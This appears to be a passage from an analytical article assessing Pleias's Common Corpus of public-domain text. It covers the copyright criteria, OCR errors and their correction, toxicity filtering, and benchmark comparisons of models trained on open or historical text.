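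In their paper on the November 2024 version, Langlais and colleagues set out stricter criteria. They applied them to certain content and to sources where they could not rely on a guarantee from an established heritage institution:

- **Authors from outside the United States:** the author must have been dead for 70 years. Pleias looked for missing dates of death in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia.
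- **Unknown authors and collective works such as newspapers:** the work must date from before 1884. One passage in the paper has "after 1884", but this is clearly a mistake.
- **American authors:** 95 years must have passed since publication. Pleias did not try to include works whose owners had failed to renew, because it lacked the legal expertise.
- **Scans:** digitisation creates no new rights. Pleias again cited Article 14, along with the usual practice of projects such as Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media library.

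The 1884 rule allows 140 years from publication: 70 for the rest of the author's life and 70 after death. It fails only if an author lived more than 70 years after publication. Applying it to newspapers would also remove almost any doubt about the copyright status of signed articles.

The search for dates of death partly addresses Kahle's point, since Pleias no longer had to rely on an uploader's judgment of a book's copyright status. It is unclear how far the search went, because Pleias also collected about two million books from the Internet Archive, three times as many as Majstorovic had, and the paper doesn't report how many the checks excluded.

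The criteria don't solve the problem of American copyright in French works. Langlais and colleagues write that the 95-year rule affects only authors born in the United States, but the Copyright Office's example of a French short story from 1935 contradicts this. The renewed appeal to Article 14 is still weak, because the article concerns visual art and the library's fee rests on other law.

Pleias also did not apply the criteria to the whole collection. The November 2024 version still includes American newspapers up to 1963, although the 95-year rule would exclude the later decades. It also includes German newspapers up to 1957 and Europeana newspapers up to 1990, far past the 1884 limit. Pleias may have counted these newspapers as vouched for by a heritage institution. That would be generous for the American ones, since the Library of Congress, in the statement Langlais quoted on the original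 card, tells users to "determine for yourself" whether an item is in copyright.

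## Did it show that a model can be trained without copyrighted text?

The March 2024 release could not show this, because Pleias published text but no model. Copyright problems aside, it did show that developers could share enough old text to train a moderately sized model, but not whether such a model would be useful. Researchers have since trained several models on only old text, and the best one scores only slightly higher than a model OpenAI released in 2019. The stronger models built without unlicensed text were trained mostly on modern writing under open licences.

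### First reactions

Early notices mostly repeated Pleias's claims. NISO, an American standards body for libraries and publishers, listed all four on the day of the release, including the one about training. INIST, the documentation institute of France's national research centre, copied part of Pleias's announcement without comment.

Open Future welcomed the release but pointed out that public-domain datasets lack recent information, since copyright has expired only on older works. It wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they could compete with datasets that include newer, copyrighted material.

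At the start of May 2026, the collection's Hugging Face page showed about 1,030 downloads for the French books, 952 for the US newspapers and 691 for the French newspapers. The site normally counts only downloads from the past month, not all those since 2024, and a download doesn't mean that anyone trained a model. The dataset with the most likes, 189, was Majstorovic's set of Internet Archive books, which no longer contained any text.

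### What the errors cost

Text quality was one of the main criticisms of the release, as Pleias acknowledged five weeks later. According to Pleias' *Post-OCR-Correction* (2024), many of the texts had an error at least every ten words, and some had far more. In the *Omaha Daily Bee* of 25 June 1890, a headline about a fire in Blue Hill, Nebraska, came out like this:

> Tlio Amount of lnmnc Done Iloimlily Kutlmnted .nt Over Fifty Thousand DollurH

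A person can work out from the garbled text that the damage was "roughly estimated" at over fifty thousand dollars, but a language model learns to predict the text exactly as it appears, so some of its training goes into strings like "Iloimlily".

A high OCR quality score doesn't guarantee clean text in the French newspapers. The October 1858 item from *L'Apiculteur* scores 99, but in the dataset's preview the line giving its subscription price begins "Prix de Inboiinemcnt", where the page must have had "Prix de l'abonnement". The item runs to 1,060 pages, so one garbled title page would hardly affect the score.

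Some OCR errors are harder to spot because they produce real words. The software tends to replace an unclear word with one that is common today. For example, Pleias reports that "internet" appears in 19th-century works, usually in place of "interest".

Newspaper layout causes further damage, because the Library of Congress supplies the text of each page as a single block. In 2023, before Langlais converted the same files, *American Stories* described them as not good enough to train a large language model to understand historical English.

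*American Stories* went back to the page images instead. Its software located the articles, headlines and advertisements on each page, and a classifier marked 335 million of the 438 million article regions as legible, 77 million as borderline and 26 million as illegible. New OCR software skipped the illegible regions and read the rest, and a set of rules joined headlines to their articles. On ten pages that students had typed out by hand, 5.1 per cent of the characters in the finished text were wrong, or 4.4 per cent after a spellcheck. *American Stories* left out advertisements, tables and foreign-language newspapers.

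Langlais recommended this version, *American Stories*, for its better text. He said it was a fifth of the material, but its share of the words may be higher. It has 65.6 billion tokens, a third of the 199 billion that Pleias later counted for the full set. At 1.3 to 1.6 tokens per word, *American Stories* has 41 to 50 billion words, at least twice as many as a one-fifth share would give.

The best measurement of how much OCR errors impair a model's learning comes from Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, a report on a model trained on text from before 1931. They trained models on OCR versions and human transcriptions of the same works, then compared them on 63 tests. For the same amount of computing, the raw OCR text gave only 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of the human transcriptions. Cleaning the text with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to about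 70 per cent. Pleias still planned to correct the OCR in its French and American newspapers when it released them, so anyone who trained on the uncorrected files would probably have seen a similar loss of efficiency.

### Correcting the text

Pleias began by having a language model correct a sample. The corrected text, released in April 2024, is in French, English, Italian and German and contains about 980 million words, or 0.2 per cent of the announced size of Common Corpus.

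The corrected Omaha headline reads "The Amount of Damage Done Is Estimated at Over Fifty Thousand Dollars", which is a great improvement but omits the word "roughly". In the same article, the model changed the time "2M" to 2:30, as Pleias pointed out. It also changed "Special Tele-pram" to "Special Telegraph", when the paper almost certainly had "Special Telegram". The corrected text doesn't mark these changes as guesses.

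Other attempts failed outright. In one example from Pleias, a model "corrected" a badly damaged New York financial report from 1853 into French, turning a volume of more than four hundred pages into one of "quatre heures et demie" (four and a half hours). Pleias also found invented and missing passages in its early tests, and advised against using the corrected text directly.

By November 2024, Pleias had a dedicated correction model, OCRonos. In *Announcing Common Corpus*, Stasenko and Langlais describe a version with only 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They write that it let them use text that was previously "not of high enough quality to be useful" for training language models. They don't specify which text, but if it included the heritage datasets from March, their account is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which presented those datasets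 as ready evidence that open training was possible.

Langlais and colleagues describe a larger version of OCRonos, built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They consider it generally faithful to the source, but say that on badly deteriorated pages it may rewrite the text instead of correcting it.

The libraries still have the page images, so another option is to run them through better OCR software. Digital Commonwealth did this for its old Massachusetts newspapers. Hugging Face and EleutherAI's *FineBooks* project is testing whether current open OCR models are good enough to do the same for public-domain books, starting with the Biodiversity Heritage Library. Levine and colleagues found that the newer systems, which are language models that can process images, are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts into the text. Those insertions ruin a model meant to contain no knowledge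 from after 1930, but they matter less to a developer who only wants text free of copyright.

### Offensive content

Old books and newspapers also contain views that few developers would want a model to repeat. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a study by Pleias and outside researchers, describes an attempt to filter out such views. It dates most of Common Corpus to the 18th and 19th centuries. The newspapers are somewhat later. Observable's *French public domain newspapers*, a set of charts based on the French dataset, dates most of it to between 1850 and 1950, and most of *American Stories* comes from the early 20th century.

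Existing toxicity filters, trained on web text, worked badly. The one that Arnett and colleagues tried gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words can also flag harmless text. In one newspaper dataset, the word "bitch" was common and always referred to a dog or another animal.

The team therefore built a new filter in several steps:

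1. They rated a small sample of 15 passages by hand and compared three language models against those ratings. Llama 3.1 came closest.
2. Llama 3.1 then rated two million passages from 13 datasets. It gave each passage a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability.
3. They used about 640,000 of the rated passages to train Celadon, a much smaller model that rates 100,000 passages in 5 minutes. Llama needed almost three and a half hours.
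4. Passages with a total score of up to 3 stay as they are, unless a single category scores the full 3. Those passages, and any with a total of 4 to 6, get a content warning written by Llama. From 7 upwards, Llama rewrites the passage to remove the offensive content.

Outside the violence category, generally fewer than 5 per cent of passages scored above 0 for any one type of bias. Most of the text would therefore stay unchanged. The team wanted this because public-domain text is scarce and its historical character is part of its value.

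Celadon's accuracy is harder to judge. It agreed with Llama's ratings 80 per cent of the time on violence and at least 93 per cent in the other categories, but a filter that almost always gave a score of 0 would do nearly as well. After weighting for how rare the higher scores are, Arnett and colleagues put its accuracy at 70 to 75 per cent. That figure still measures agreement with Llama, whose ratings were checked against 15 human-rated passages. The study tests only the filter, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained on the filtered text would behave better.

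Both repairs rely on Llama, which Meta did not train on openly licensed text alone. This matters to a developer who wants a model that does not depend on copyrighted work, because Llama would have generated some of the training text, though it may not matter to one who only wants a usable dataset. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, exclude all text generated by language models for this reason. They argue that nobody has yet established whether a developer may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

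### Models trained on modern open text

Pleias later trained its own models, but on the November 2024 version of Common Corpus, more than half of which is government, scientific, web and other non-heritage text. It trained a 350-million-parameter model on a filtered subset of about a trillion tokens, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset plus three passes over that subset.

Langlais and colleagues tested both models in several languages and concluded that the models perform comparably to others of their size. This is true for grammar. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the correct sentence of a pair, the larger model scored 79.7 per cent and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 79.9.

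The Pleias model did less well on tests of common sense. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, it scored 52.6 per cent and Gemma 59.4. On XCOPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, the scores were 54.1 and 59.3. Both tests offer two answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Small models generally do poorly on these tests, and the open OLMo 1B did slightly worse than the Pleias model, but the results are not strong evidence that the data is useful. In the same paper, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, Langlais and colleagues concede that Common Corpus is "only large enough to train small models", and the March 2024 release was smaller than the version they describe.

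Common Pile provides better evidence that developers can do without unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues, who include Majstorovic, trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar amounts of computing and released in 2023. Common Pile contains old books, but also research papers, program code, Wikipedia, online forums and the transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Its success therefore owes a lot to modern authors who chose open licences, and it doesn't show how well a model would perform if trained only on public-domain books and newspapers.

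Kandpal and colleagues also compared their dataset, Common Pile, with Common Corpus under controlled conditions and report that Common Pile produced "substantially more performant" models. They again used the November 2024 version of Common Corpus. It is about the same size in terabytes as Common Pile but covers many more languages, and having much less English probably explains part of the gap. Scanning errors may explain some of the rest, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

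### Models trained only on old text

Nobody seems to have released a general-purpose model trained only on the March 2024 datasets. The closest is StoriesLM, a family of small models trained on *American Stories*, a cleaned version of the same American newspapers. Each model has 110 million parameters and is of a type that researchers use to analyse text rather than generate it.

Several teams have since trained larger models on other historical collections. The most useful for judging Common Corpus is talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is almost as much as the strict count of the March release, 268 to 330 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues credit the Internet Archive, Common Pile and the Institutional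 Data Initiative (which published the Harvard books), but not Common Corpus. They used only text from before 1931 because of American copyright law, so some of it may still be protected in Europe.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with talkie and other models. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, 98 per cent of them from the Harvard books. The comparison used two sets of multiple-choice science questions, one easy and one hard, and HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on each.

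| Model | Date of text | Parameters | Easy science | Hard science | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
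| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's model from 2019, and scores one to seven percentage points higher. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model from Alibaba, scores far higher than both.

The table is a little unfair to the historical models, because some questions assume knowledge that nobody had in 1930. Levine and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing Talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie scored lower than its twin on average, and removing the anachronistic questions closed about half the gap on knowledge tests. The two scored similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and the range of subjects in old books account for much of the remaining difference.

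Some gaps come from the age of the text rather than from scanning. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier has no computer programs in its training data. When Levine and colleagues gave such models several examples of Python code, the models solved a few problems, but only with single-line programs or small changes to the examples.

The amount of text matters too. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on 28,035 Victorian books from the British Library, about 2.9 billion tokens. Willison (2026) had hoped for this kind of model when Common Corpus came out, but in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* he called it "pretty terrible". He cited a 2022 rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Mr. Chatterbox falls well short of this ratio, while Talkie meets it exactly. By the same rule, the March release has enough text, on the strict count, for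 a model of 13 to 16 billion parameters. But developers now go far beyond this ratio. Alibaba trained even its 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 36 trillion tokens, over a hundred times the strict count.

Turning these models into chatbots has so far required help from modern ones. Venturella used conversations generated by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. For talkie, Levine and colleagues started with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used one Claude model to judge the answers and another as a conversation partner. Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares the title *Introducing talkie* with their report, accepts the base model but not the chat version as trained entirely on out-of-copyright text. Luo and colleagues came closer to a chat model trained only on such text by taking TypewriterLM's answers from documents written before 1913, though they had Claude write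 the first thousand questions to go with them.

A historical model can do worse than a modern one, even on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent earlier periods. Talkie's base version led in every category when the test measured which answers each model assigned the highest probability. But when the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 per cent on knowledge questions, against 98.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

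Most of these teams wanted models with no knowledge of later events, for instance to test whether a model could have predicted an event or arrived at an invention. They were not trying to replace commercial models, and their work is close to the "interesting experiment" that OpenAI had described to the House of Lords. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses a proposal for psychologists to question such models in place of people from the past. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, notes that its models are outdated on purpose, whereas earlier research treated outdated knowledge as a defect.

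In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and expected that to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.
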